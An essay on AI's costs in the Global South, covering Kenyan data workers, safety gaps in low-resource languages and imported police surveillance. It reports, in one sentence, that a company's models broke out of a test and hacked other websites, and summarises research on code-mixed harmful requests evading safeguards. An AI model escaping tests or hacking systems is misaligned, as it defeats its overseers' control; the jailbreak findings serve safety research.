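Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026) reported in *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* that Sama complained to Kenya's president about being sued. Two months after Meta lost its appeal, the government proposed a bill that would make the outsourcing firm answerable for any claim by its employees. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates corporations, points out in *Kenya* that workers could then still sue Sama but not Meta. In December 2024 President William Ruto told Sama's representative at a public meeting that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter", and said the firm had been about to move most of its operations to Uganda. Meta denies lobbying for the bill.

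Tech workers went to court to challenge the Kenyan government's push to protect Big Tech, according to The Standard's *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown*. The government has not been entirely consistent, because a 2025 bill would let people sue foreign companies that have never registered in Kenya, according to Lawi (2025) in *Foreign companies without local presence to sue, be sued in Kenya*. Its main worry is losing jobs. Opponents of holding Meta liable say that foreign firms would take their business elsewhere, and Kenya has many young people looking for work.

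### Are these jobs better than the alternatives?

The companies' most common defence is that they pay well by local standards. Scale AI says its hourly rates at least match the minimum wage wherever it operates. Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, argued that wages far above local rates would distort the local economy.

This defence is partly right. Posada's family turned to Hive because they had nothing better, and closing the platform would have made them poorer. Anyone who wants to ban such work, or would make it too expensive to offer, ought to say what the workers should do instead. But the defence covers only pay. It does not justify hiding what the job involves or forbidding people to speak about it for five years. Motaung's complaint is that nobody told him what the job was, not that it was worse than unemployment. A person who does not know what a job involves cannot compare it with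 the alternatives.

A harder problem is that companies can move the work to other countries. After Sama closed its moderation centre, Meta's work went to Ghana, and Mutemi told SOMO that other governments are now scared to enforce their laws. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* describes how heavily Sama's Nairobi workforce had come to depend on Meta. Richer countries face this problem too. In Barcelona, 2,062 people who moderated for Meta lost their jobs in 2025 when their employer's contract ended. According to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026), more than half had already taken legal action, alleging that their pay depended on their language and origin, and a union calls the layoffs retaliation.

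A country that raises its standards alone, or a union that wins a good contract in one city, therefore risks losing the work. If clients were liable wherever the work was done, they would save less by moving it, which is one reason the coalitions want responsibility to extend along the whole AI value chain. Such a rule would not stop companies from automating the work. Automation would mean fewer people had to watch the worst material, but many of those spared would lose their income.

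### Unions and the new convention

Workers have begun to organise across employers and borders. More than 150 moderators in Nairobi voted to form a union in May 2023, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*. Kenya's Data Labelers Association followed in 2025, representing people who do work ranging from tagging images to training chatbots. In Nairobi that April, unions from countries including Kenya, Ghana, Colombia and the Philippines founded a global alliance of content moderators. It wants limits on exposure to distressing material, realistic targets and counselling that continues after a contract ends. An alliance across countries makes sense because none of these groups can strike effectively while the client can send the queue of posts to another country overnight.

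Governments have set a common standard for part of the industry. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency where governments, employers and unions negotiate labour rules, adopted Convention No. 193 on work in the platform economy. The vote was 406 to 8, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers* notes that the United States voted against it. The treaty covers pay, health and safety, social security and management by algorithm. It binds only the countries that ratify it, and their governments must then enforce it.

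Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the activities the convention addresses. The convention applies to the self-employed as well as to employees, according to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026), so it would cover Posada's family if Venezuela ratified it. It less clearly covers Sama's moderators, who worked in an office for an outsourcing firm, because a government could argue that such a firm is not a digital labour platform. Equidem had asked negotiators to deal with this arrangement. Its *Realising Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2025) drew on interviews with more than 200 delivery riders and data workers whom platforms hire through intermediaries.

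### Two claims about safety

Campaigners make two different claims when they call the treatment of data workers an AI safety problem. One is that exploiting these workers is itself a safety failure. The other is that bad working conditions make the resulting models less safe.

The evidence for the first is the injury to the workers. Engineers who study the safety of a chemical plant consider the people who work there, and there is no obvious reason to treat training a filter differently. The injuries largely meet the test proposed earlier for an AI safety harm, if that test covers making a system as well as using it. Someone has to look at the material to train the filter, and shorter shifts or better counselling would reduce the damage. The OECD's incident monitor already lists what happened to Sama's smart-glasses workers as an AI incident, in *Meta's AI Smart Glasses Lead to Worker Harm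 and Privacy Violations* (2026). The listing carries little authority, though, because software wrote the summary and the OECD does not present it as an official view.

Low pay is harder to treat as an AI safety problem, because garment workers are badly paid too and labour law has better tools for that than a safety institute has. But low pay cannot be fully separated from the harm of viewing disturbing material, because poverty keeps people in the job. One moderator told the Kenyan court that on his first day he watched five men dig their own graves before militants killed them, and that he carried on because he did not want to lose the job.

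The second claim sounds plausible. Suppose three people label each text as safe or unsafe, and the majority decides. If each is wrong 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases. If fatigue and tight targets raise each person's error rate to 20%, the majority is wrong in 10.4% of cases, nearly four times as often. If all three misread the instructions in the same way, voting does not help.

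There is little evidence that this happens in practice. In experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk published in 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that higher pay led people to do more tasks but not to do them better. The tasks were sorting images and solving word puzzles, so we can infer little from them about the effect of watching violence for eight hours. Nobody seems to have trained the same filter twice, once on labels from well-treated workers and once on labels from exhausted ones, and compared the results.

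There is better evidence that silencing data workers puts users at risk. Sama's workers noticed that the smart glasses were recording people who probably did not know that strangers would watch the footage. Testing the model's abilities would not have revealed this danger to users. The public learned of it because some workers spoke to journalists despite their confidentiality agreements. Letting data workers report such problems without losing their jobs would also protect users, whether or not it made the labels more accurate.

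Campaigners should still be careful about arguing for decent conditions on the grounds that they produce better models. That argument would fail if a company one day showed that tired, frightened people label as accurately as anyone else, even though the moderators in Nairobi would be just as ill.

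## Languages left out of safety training and testing

Companies offer the same chatbots almost everywhere but train and test the safeguards mostly in English. A safety filter built on labels made by workers in Nairobi may therefore protect people well in English but badly in the languages those workers speak at home.

According to Jordan News' *The AI Safety Problem That Isn't Getting Enough Attention*, Chandran (2026) reported that safety work still concentrates on the needs of wealthier, English-speaking countries, so existing safeguards may protect other users less well. Her article, *AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere*, appeared in Rest of World, a news site about technology outside the West. It described this danger as getting less attention than the one it opened with, OpenAI's decision in mid-2026 to pause training on a model, weeks after its models had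 broken out of a test and hacked other websites.

A blog post about her article, *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes*, compares this with Facebook's neglect of Myanmar. Amnesty International says Facebook's algorithms intensified hatred of the Rohingya before the security forces' atrocities in 2017. The comparison is a fair warning to companies that expand faster than they learn their users' languages, but it is limited because a chatbot's bad answer usually reaches one person, while Facebook's algorithms spread posts to large audiences.

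### How a language falls behind

A language model learns mainly from text, much of it from the internet. Ten languages account for 82% of internet content, according to *How Measurement Can Fix Content Moderation's Language Equity Gap* (Mukherjee and Mathew, 2026). *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) examined FineWeb2, a public collection of more than 4 billion web documents in languages other than English. Russian accounts for 605 million of them and French for 332 million, while all African languages together account for less than 0.5%.

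With so little text, a model learns only weak connections between words and their meanings. Across 14 African languages, OpenAI's GPT-4o generally did better in those with more text. The rank correlation between amount of text and performance was 0.85 for sorting texts by topic and 0.64 for translation, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Azime and colleagues acknowledge that 14 languages are too few for a firm conclusion. The amount of text is also not the only factor, and they suspect that one Google model translated Amharic poorly because it has trouble splitting the Amharic script into usable pieces.

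After this first stage, the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and handle sensitive questions carefully, mostly with English examples. This training can carry over to another language if the model connects that language's words with the same ideas. If the connection is weak, the model may miss a dangerous request or misread a harmless one. Later corrections to a model can also fail to carry over. Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, summarise four studies that they and their colleagues published in 2025. In one, they corrected facts inside models in English and then checked eight languages. The corrections often failed to reach Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, so even a widely spoken language can lack good data.

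Tests in English cannot reveal any of this. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review in which every public safety dataset included English and only two included another language, Chinese. There are more multilingual tests now, but *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu) reviewed 37 benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026, 27 of them on safety, and concluded that most still suit English-dominant settings.

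Developers can cheaply produce tests in other languages by translating English questions with software. But this software works worst in the languages with the least available text, so the tests are least reliable for the people who need them most. Azime and colleagues warn that safety problems in these languages can therefore go unnoticed.

In Latin America, the problem mainly affects speakers of indigenous languages such as Quechua and Guaraní, because most people there speak Spanish or Portuguese, which have plenty of training text. The evidence below comes mostly from Africa and South Asia.

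### Literal translation and mixed speech

Suppose a pregnant woman tells a health chatbot in her own language that her waters have broken, and the software translates this for the model as "I have thrown away water". Each word may be translated defensibly, but the sentence no longer shows that she is about to give birth. If she had written in English, the chatbot would probably have told her to call a midwife.

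The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026), from a panel of 40 experts, describes translation errors in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Software translated "smallpox" as "syphilis" and "gonorrhoea" as "diabetes". It also changed a sentence telling patients they had received intravenous antibiotics into one saying they had received intravenous insecticides. The report does not name the software or give an error rate, so it does not show how often such errors occur.

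The panel concludes that AI systems are not ready for high-stakes use in a language unless somebody has adapted, restricted and tested them for that language. It also describes health workers in Rwanda who responded well to a clinical app that translates to and from Kinyarwanda, so keeping AI out of every clinic where people do not speak English would also have drawbacks. Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied eight AI projects across seven countries and 18 languages, and found that language and safety were two of the six factors that shaped how developers designed them.

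Many people also switch languages within a sentence, as speakers of Hindi and English do every day. In another study that Banerjee and colleagues summarise, harmful requests succeeded about 9% of the time in English but about 69% in mixed language, and above 90% in some Arabic and Hindi cases. The weakness also appeared in messages that people had written for their own purposes. The researchers think the models gave too little weight to words that signal danger, and a correction based on this idea recovered about 80% of the lost safety.

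The researchers found a similar pattern in a benchmark of 3,150 harmful or borderline requests in ten languages. Openly available models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families gave far more unsafe answers in languages such as Bengali and Swahili than in English. The researchers then changed about 3% of each model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its answers, and report better safety in all ten languages with no loss of general ability. If this result holds up, developers could close much of the gap without waiting for more text in these languages. But the researchers were testing their own method, and outsiders can apply it only to models whose parameters the developer has published.

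These success rates mostly measure what happens when someone asks for something harmful. They are much weaker evidence of how often an innocent question gets a dangerous answer, as when a mother asks about her child's medicine. Campaigners usually have people like her in mind, and the evidence of harm to such people consists more of examples like the Tigrinya translations than of measured rates.

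Even an accurate translation can miss what people in a particular place find harmful. Banerjee's group tested models on subjects such as religion, migration and corruption across 11 cultures. Some models that looked safe on standard measures of offensive language gave answers that local reviewers judged insensitive or harmful. Training on the reviewers' preferences reduced the problem. In *Digital Sovereignty Means Breaking the Western Monopoly on AI Meaning* (2026), Mukherjee and Mathew argue that very few people now have the power to decide what counts as harm, humour or a threat in languages such as Kannada and Amharic.

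Local reviewers are better placed to decide this than engineers in California, but they will not always agree with one another. One reviewer may see a joke about a politician as an insult, while another sees it as fair criticism. If a government chooses the reviewers, a model trained on their judgments could protect officials. It therefore matters who selects the reviewers and whether they include minorities.

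### What an average hides

A developer can test a model in several languages and still report an overall failure rate that hides a much higher rate in one of them. In an invented example, a developer asks a model 1,000 risky questions. Of these, 950 are in English and produce 19 unsafe answers, a failure rate of 2%. The other 50 are in another language and produce 15 unsafe answers, a rate of 30%. The developer adds these up to get 34 unsafe answers and reports a failure rate of 3.4%.

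The average also gives the developer a reason to keep working on English. Halving the English rate would lower the average to 2.45%. Halving the other language's rate would lower it only to 2.65%, even though it would prevent 15 unsafe answers per 100 questions in that language, compared with one per 100 in English.

This is why campaigners want failure rates for each language, as Mukherjee and Mathew do for content moderation. Companies would also have to ask more questions in each language, because a measured failure rate of 30% on only 50 questions is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 44%. At the New Delhi summit, developers made a non-binding commitment to evaluate their models in multiple languages, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All*.

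A separate failure rate for each language still does not show why the model fails. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, argue that the usual measure, the share of harmful requests that succeed, mixes several causes, and they propose a statistical model to separate them. The remedy depends on the cause. A model that cannot understand Wolof needs more Wolof text, while one that understands a harmful request in Hindi but does not refuse it needs more safety training in Hindi. The test itself may also be at fault, because a bad translation can make a request easier or harder to refuse.

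### Which African languages are ready for testing

Nobody can test every language at once, so researchers have to decide where to start. Azime and colleagues asked which African languages are the best candidates for future AI safety benchmarks. They did the work within the Masakhane network, with a grant from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. They considered four factors:

- how much text and other material exists for building AI in the language;
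- how well existing models perform in it on established tests, especially in translation;
- how many people speak it;
- whether it is spoken in a country with a national AI policy.

The researchers sorted the languages into four classes. A language could be in the top three classes only if it appeared in FLORES-200, a widely used set of sentences translated into about 200 languages. They made an exception for Nigerian Pidgin because so many people speak it.

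| Class | Languages |
|---|---|
| Fully ready (15) | Afrikaans, Amharic, Egyptian Arabic, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Nigerian Pidgin, Northern Sotho, Nyanja, Shona, Somali, Southern Sotho, Swahili, Yoruba, Zulu |
| Mostly ready (10) | Bemba, Rundi, Swati, Tsonga, Tswana, Tumbuka, Tunisian Arabic, Twi, West Central Oromo, Xhosa |
| Emerging (33, counting two scripts each for Central Kanuri and Tamasheq) | Akan, Bambara, Central Atlas Tamazight, Central Kanuri, Chokwe, Dyula, Ewe, Fon, Ganda, Kabiyè, Kabuverdianu, Kabyle, Kamba, Kikongo, Kikuyu, Kimbundu, Lingala, Luba-Kasai, Luo, Moroccan Arabic, Mossi, Nigerian Fulfulde, N'ko, Nuer, Plateau Malagasy, Sango, Southwestern Dinka, Tamasheq, Tigrinya, Umbundu, Wolof |
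| Foundational support needed | All other African languages, such as Tigré and Wolaytta |

A "fully ready" language has enough resources for researchers to build a safety test, but AI may still be unsafe in it. GPT-4o often failed to reply in Sotho, Swati or Oromo when the researchers wrote to it in those languages, even though both kinds of Sotho are in the top class and Swati and Oromo are in the next. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, so nearly all of them fall into the lowest class.

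Some of the sorting is debatable. Twi is a form of Akan, but it ranks a class higher because datasets label the two separately. The policy factor is probably the weakest, because little-known policies are unlikely to make a chatbot safer in a language such as Hausa. The researchers counted only 12 of Africa's 54 countries as having a national AI policy, and most of their survey respondents did not know whether their own country had a strategy.

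Building tests in this order means starting with the languages where models already work best. That makes sense if the aim is to produce a good benchmark quickly, because test writers need reliable texts and translations. But Tigrinya, the language in which the antibiotics became insecticides, is only classed as "emerging". Native speakers of such languages could write a short test on the most dangerous subjects, such as medicine doses and emergency advice, without waiting for a full benchmark.

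### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

The UN panel wrote that performance gaps between dominant and underrepresented languages are not narrowing. It cited two surveys of research on bias and a list of research questions as support, so it's unclear whether anyone had given the same tests to successive models.

The readiness report includes scores for the 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, released in 2024, and Gemma 3, released in 2025. Across seven tasks, the average English score stayed at about 80 out of 100, while the average for 14 African languages rose from 43.5 to 52.6, shrinking the gap from 37 points to 27. But scores for translation into African languages fell from 39.1 to 33.1. The strongest model in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, scored 81 in English and 67 in the African languages.

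Models do better in South Asian languages than in African ones. In a separate comparison of three simpler tasks, the best of three models averaged 77.5% in African languages, 87% in South Asian languages and 93.1% in the languages of western, northern and southern Europe.

All of these models date from 2024 or 2025. People now use much more capable ones, so the gap in ability may be considerably smaller.

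Safety in a language may not improve as fast as a model's understanding of it. A model that barely understands a language cannot give much help to someone who wants to do harm in it. As its understanding improves, its harmful answers become more useful, unless the safeguards improve at least as fast. Studies from 2026 still find weaker safeguards outside English. Zhang and colleagues, who last revised their paper in August, treat this as an established problem that needs explaining. Tech Policy Press' *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded* describes a 2026 benchmark in which safeguards that held in English became much weaker in West African languages.

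The gap between languages in what models can do is probably narrowing at least somewhat. But nobody outside the companies can say how the newest models compare with older ones on safety until someone publishes results by language.

### Who owns the data

Part of the remedy is to collect more text and speech in these languages. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025), written at the AI company Cohere, asks governments to support the creation of such datasets. But the people who supply the data may get little in return. Suppose volunteers in Uganda record hundreds of hours of Luganda speech, and a foreign company uses the recordings to build a voice assistant to sell to Ugandan hospitals. Luganda speakers would then have AI in their language, but no share of the income and no say in how the assistant worked.

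The Masakhane African Languages Hub wants to prevent this kind of extraction. Its goal is "African linguistic sovereignty", which it describes in Research ICT Africa's *Architecting African linguistic sovereignty* as the ability of African languages to thrive digitally under local ownership and control. The Hub's leader, Chenai Chair, previously worked in digital rights and founded a group called My Data Rights (Africa), according to the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026).

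The Hub wants contributors to receive a full explanation in a language they understand, and wants data collectors to use the data only for purposes the contributors agreed to. It says communities should get fair pay, access to the resulting technology and a say in how others use it. The Hub also wants African infrastructure and models that work despite weak internet connections and power cuts. It is developing tests that include dialects and switching between languages, which would help reveal the weakness that Banerjee's group found in mixed speech. By 2030 it hopes to give a billion Africans access to AI in more than 50 languages.

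Keeping ownership of a dataset is hard to combine with sharing it openly. Researchers with little money depend on free datasets, but large companies can download them too. A licence can forbid commercial use or require payment, but enforcing it against a foreign company takes lawyers, and a strict licence may also prevent a start-up in Kampala from using the data.

A language has no obvious owner. Swahili speakers live in several countries and have never chosen anyone to negotiate for them. The Hub describes itself as a standard-setter and wants linguists, sociologists and civil society to share in decisions. Its standards will have more authority if the people who recorded the speech can also refuse a deal that the experts like.

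Better language tools could also make surveillance easier, a danger missing from the Hub's statement. If police record thousands of phone calls in a language that no software can transcribe, they have to pay people to listen. Accurate speech recognition would let them search every call for a name. The same software could transcribe a farmer's question to an advice line, so developers cannot remove the capability that helps police without also losing this use.

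The Hub's rule on agreed purposes would forbid such use, but a police force that ignores privacy law is unlikely to respect the licence on a dataset. Contributors also cannot easily withdraw their recordings once a model has been trained on them. A community that distrusts its government could reasonably keep some recordings out of public datasets, even if that makes chatbots worse in its language.

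## Imported surveillance systems

Many governments in Africa, Latin America and South Asia already own software that searches street-camera video for particular people and cars. The cameras send video to a control centre, where facial-recognition software turns each face into a set of numbers and compares it with those of people on a watchlist, such as fugitives or missing children. If two sets are similar enough, the software alerts an officer, who can send a patrol to stop the person. Related software reads number plates, so police can follow a car across a city.

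The fullest count of spending in Africa comes from the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, and the African Digital Rights Network. They found that 11 governments had spent at least $2 billion on surveillance systems, according to Global Issues' *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). Nigeria had spent more than $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million. That comes to about $360 per inhabitant in Mauritius and about $2 in Nigeria. The real total is higher, because the researchers found no figures for two of the countries and incomplete accounts for the other nine.

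In the Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023), the same network put just five governments' surveillance spending at $1 billion or more a year. The two figures are not comparable because the 2023 figure also covers tools for intercepting calls and monitoring the internet.

### How a system reaches the street

Governments often buy imported surveillance systems with loans. Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) describes a typical deal, in which the state-owned China Eximbank might lend a government $250 million on easy terms. The government must spend it on cameras from Hikvision and a control centre from Huawei or ZTE, all Chinese companies. The loan lets a ministry buy a whole system without having the money upfront, but it leaves a cheaper rival little chance of winning the contract.

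Wairagala Wakabi, who directs CIPESA and co-edited the IDS report, said in CIVICUS's April 2026 interview *AI* that the packages usually include software, training and technical support. The buyer then depends on the vendor for repairs and upgrades. Wakabi also said that parliaments and the public rarely learn how a system works or who can see the data.

Governments also tend to install these systems without an impact assessment, which would establish beforehand who may search the footage, how long police keep it and what happens after a mistake. UG Standard (2025) reported that Uganda bought a vehicle-tracking system from a Russian company without the competitive bidding its procurement laws require. The digital-rights group Thraets says in *Uganda is tracking its vehicles* (2026) that a parliamentary inquiry has produced no sign of an impact assessment and that no published rule sets out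 who may look up a car's location.

A typical African purchase includes 2,000 to 5,000 cameras, according to ADF Magazine, a US military publication that draws on the IDS report. The software can compare their footage with identity registers, driving licences and telephone records.

Once a system is running, police can give it a new purpose by adding names to the watchlist or connecting another database. Delhi's police acquired facial recognition in 2018, after a court pressed them to trace missing children. By the end of 2019, they were using it to screen the crowd at a prime minister's rally against images from earlier protests. In March 2020, India's home minister told parliament that the software had helped identify more than 1,100 people after deadly riots in the city.

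People harmed by a surveillance error can do little about it. The IDS researchers found that none of the 11 countries offered adequate remedies. A person stopped by police may never learn that software picked her out, so she does not know what to challenge. Ugandan motorists face a fine for ignoring a traffic officer, but one told UG Standard that he received an automated ticket for passing a red light after an officer had waved him through.

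### Who sells and who chooses

Nyabiage's *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa* reports that Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries. Jili's *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa* (2025) reports that 16 African governments were using Huawei's surveillance technology by late 2025. Firms from the United States, Israel and South Korea also sell systems for watching public spaces.

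Israeli and European companies are better known for tools that break into phones. In a report that Kisakye summarised for The Observer in Kampala, the Ugandan rights group Unwanted Witness says that Zimbabwe has used interception technology from the Israeli-founded company Circles since 2013, and that Rwanda targeted more than 3,500 phone numbers with Pegasus, spyware from Israel's NSO Group. Uganda's government bought surveillance technology from the British-based firm Gamma Group before the country's 2016 election and reportedly used it to spy on the president's opponents.

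Rights groups discuss phone spyware and cameras together because police can use both against the same person. But the spyware does not depend on AI, and a ban on facial recognition would not affect it.

Vendor pressure only partly explains why African governments buy imported surveillance systems. In DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023), Bulelani Jili argues that African leaders choose Chinese systems because they are available, affordable and promise to help with crime and poor infrastructure. He also warns against romanticising these choices, since governments make them under serious constraints.

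Zimbabwe's government asked for a discount in a deal with CloudWalk, a Chinese company that wanted images of Black faces to improve its software. The deal stalled after officials learned that the facial data would go to China, according to the Zimbabwe Independent.

### Police cameras in Uganda

In 2019 Uganda's parliament approved a $104 million loan from Standard Chartered, a British bank, for a national camera network. The project cost $126.2 million and Huawei was the contractor, according to Nile Post's *Gov’t seeks to borrow 104 million dollars from Standard Chartered Bank*. A parliamentary committee warned that the loan was too expensive, and a minister admitted that 446 of the cameras already installed were not yet connected (PML Daily, 2019). One member asked whether it made sense to spend 12 years repaying a loan for cameras that might not work. Parliament of Uganda's *Parliament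 passes loan for CCTV network expansion* describes a debate about price, quality and crime, with no mention of privacy.

The police used the network politically within two years. In November 2020, the arrest of two presidential candidates set off protests in which more than 50 people died. Police confirmed that the cameras had helped them find some of the more than 836 people they arrested, according to a Quartz report reproduced in the AI Incident Database (*Uganda is using Huawei’s facial recognition tech to crack down on dissent*, 2020). Later accounts have exaggerated this, including *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), which states that police credited the cameras with tracking down all 836. It is also unclear how many suspects were recognised by the software and how many were spotted by officers watching ordinary video.

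The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Huawei staff helped Ugandan officials hack the messages of the opposition politician Bobi Wine. Huawei denied it.

Entebbe News' *Top officials in police, Internal Affairs under probe in CCTV payment scandal* (2026) reported that Uganda's police had installed 5,709 cameras by May 2026, though vandalism and roadworks often disabled some of them. That month President Yoweri Museveni sent three officials on leave over claims that they had demanded kickbacks from the firm maintaining the cameras. allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) stated that investigators reportedly found no evidence of bribery and that two of the three officials returned to work.

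The Russian vehicle-tracking system has had more scrutiny. A parliamentary committee is investigating why its reported cost rose from $123 million to $257 million, and in October Museveni summoned the contractor to explain, allAfrica reported. Privacy has also come up this time. The committee found that the new number plates come with a tracking device inside the vehicle, and its chair asked how a private company had gained access to the police command centre.

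### Traffic cameras in Zimbabwe

Zimbabwe's government presents its cameras mainly as a road safety measure. By May 2026, Harare, Bulawayo, Mutare and Victoria Falls had cameras that could recognise faces and number plates, according to CITE's *Zim’s AI surveillance cameras spark constitutional concerns*. Lawyers told CITE that no specific law authorises mass surveillance in public places. Bulawayo24's *Harare nears completion of AI traffic camera rollout* reported that police in the capital were close to finishing a system at 20 large intersections. The details of the contract are hard for outsiders to establish, but Privacy International cites reports from 2020 that Huawei had already received $20 million for a grid of public cameras.

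The evidence of harm is weaker in Zimbabwe than in Uganda. Wakabi told CIVICUS that Zimbabwe uses the technology to suppress dissent, but IDS, in the summary issued with its report, says only that critics fear this. Segun and colleagues likewise report that activists worry about the Bulawayo cameras. Zimbabwe's record makes these fears reasonable, but nobody has published a case in which these cameras led police to a protester.

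### What the courts did in Latin America

Brazilian civil-society groups have won in court against facial recognition, but its use has since spread. In March 2022, a São Paulo judge ordered the city's metro, which carries nearly 5 million people a day, to stop using the technology. Civil-society organisations had brought the case, and the court rejected the metro's appeal in April, according to Global Voices' *Brazilian facial recognition ruling can set an important precedent for country-wide use* (2022). The software came from ISS, a US-headquartered company, according to Biometric Update's *Court orders suspension of facial recognition use in São Paulo metro*. In a separate case, a court stopped the metro operator ViaQuatro from collecting images of passengers without their consent, according to IAPP's *São Paulo court halts metro's facial recognition*.

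A year later, São Paulo's city government invited bids for Smart Sampa, a network of 20,000 cameras with facial recognition. A judge suspended the tender over data protection and racial bias, but an appeal court let it go ahead in May 2023. The court's rapporteur saw no substantiated evidence that the cameras would worsen discrimination, according to Biometric Update's *São Paulo to proceed with citywide facial recognition program*.

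In 2019, a Brazilian network of security researchers examined arrests made with facial recognition in several states and found that about 90% of the people whose race they could establish were Black. Black and mixed-race people make up a little over half of Brazil's population. The figure cannot show whether the software was biased, because the watchlists came from a justice system that already arrested Black people more often.

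Smart Sampa, São Paulo's facial recognition system, started in 2024 and now uses 40,000 cameras. Since 2022, a Brazilian campaign called Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Take my face out of your sights") has demanded a complete ban on facial recognition in policing. The AI bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 restricts the technology in public places but allows it for catching fugitives, which is Smart Sampa's main use.

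The city of Buenos Aires introduced a system for finding fugitives in April 2019. A judge suspended it in 2022, and another declared its use unconstitutional that September. The courts had learned that the city had obtained biometric data on millions of people from the national identity registry, although the fugitive list contained only tens of thousands. An appeal court upheld the ruling in April 2023. It objected to the city running the system without the oversight its own law required, which left open the possibility of restarting it with proper safeguards.

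Indian courts have been slower. Police in Hyderabad, the capital of Telangana state, stopped the activist S.Q. Masood in May 2021, told him to remove his Covid mask and photographed him. He challenged the state's use of facial recognition, and the High Court asked the government for a reply in January 2022. More than two years later, it had not decided the case, and the police could still use the technology.

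### How many alerts are wrong

Even accurate facial recognition software can produce mostly false alarms when very few of the people it scans are wanted. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 different people in a day, and 50 of them are on the watchlist. If the software detects 90% of the wanted people and wrongly matches 0.1% of the others, it will correctly flag 45 people and wrongly flag about 100.

| | People scanned | Alerts |
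|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 50 | 45 |
| Not wanted | 99,950 | about 100 |
| Total | 100,000 | about 145 |

About 100 of the 145 alerts, or roughly two in three, are wrong. A vendor could still truthfully say that the software is right about 99.9% of innocent people.

The share of false alerts depends heavily on how many wanted people walk past. With only five, the software would produce four or five correct alerts and the same 100 wrong ones, so about 96% would be false. If the vendor cut the false match rate in the original example to 0.01%, there would be 10 wrong alerts and 45 correct ones. Police can also require a closer match before the system raises an alert, but then it misses more wanted people.

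The errors may affect some groups more than others. When the US standards agency NIST tested 189 facial-recognition algorithms in 2019, many of them wrongly matched African and East Asian faces far more often than white ones. A buyer in Kampala therefore needs to know the false match rate for Ugandans, in Kampala's light and with the cameras it has bought. Software has improved a great deal since 2019, but the buyer still cannot get that rate from a vendor's average.

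A false alert does little damage if an officer compares the two pictures and dismisses it, but a busy officer may simply trust the machine. eNCA's *Sao Paulo AI policing nabs criminals, and a few innocents*, an AFP story, gives the best public figures on what happens after such checks. In Smart Sampa's first year, errors forced police to release more than 8% of the people they had arrested as fugitives. Police released at least 59 people because the system had mistaken them for someone else. These figures count only arrests, so they leave out anyone an officer stopped, questioned and let go.

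### Why perfect accuracy would not be enough

Now suppose the software makes no mistakes and produces 50 correct alerts. If 20 of those people are wanted for robbery and the other 30 for organising a forbidden protest, police can find all 30 organisers, including about three that the faulty version would have missed. Dobbe saw this danger in accurate facial recognition.

Correct matches can also lead to wrong arrests. In 2019, police in Buenos Aires held Guillermo Ibarrola for six days over a robbery in a distant city. The software had recognised him correctly, but the official list contained his details instead of those of another man with the same name, so better face matching would not have prevented his arrest.

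These groups are also concerned about the other 99,950 people. Human-rights law generally allows a state to interfere with privacy only if a law permits it, the measure is necessary for a legitimate aim and the harm is proportionate to the benefit. Wakabi argues that mass facial recognition meets none of these conditions. He says that activists and journalists become less willing to attend protests when they know that police can identify them afterwards. This is plausible, but it is based on what people report, and nobody has measured how many stay at home.

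Rights groups disagree about how far to restrict surveillance. Tony Roberts, the other editor of the IDS report, accepts digital surveillance of terrorists and the most serious criminals. The report recommends laws that define permitted uses, limit how long companies keep data and require a judge's approval for some monitoring, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*. Brazil's campaigners want a complete ban on facial recognition in policing.

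The disagreement over whether to ban facial recognition or limit its use is mainly about whether police would obey the limits. A government that ignores limits might also ignore a ban, but outsiders can check a ban more easily. They can often find out whether a city uses facial recognition, but hardly anyone outside the control centre can see whom officers search for. A ban, or a moratorium until oversight exists, is therefore more attractive where courts and data regulators are weak.

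### Do the systems reduce crime?

Supporters of the cameras are responding to real violence. In June 2021, gunmen fired 56 bullets at the car of Katumba Wamala, then Uganda's transport minister, and killed his daughter. He told parliament in October 2026 that police cameras had helped identify the suspects now on trial, according to *Ministers Katumba, Otafiire applaud Police CCTVs in crime fight* (Kimathi, 2026). Many residents of São Paulo like Smart Sampa, which the city credits with the capture of 3,000 fugitives and nearly 4,000 arrests of people caught committing a crime (Malay Mail, 2026).

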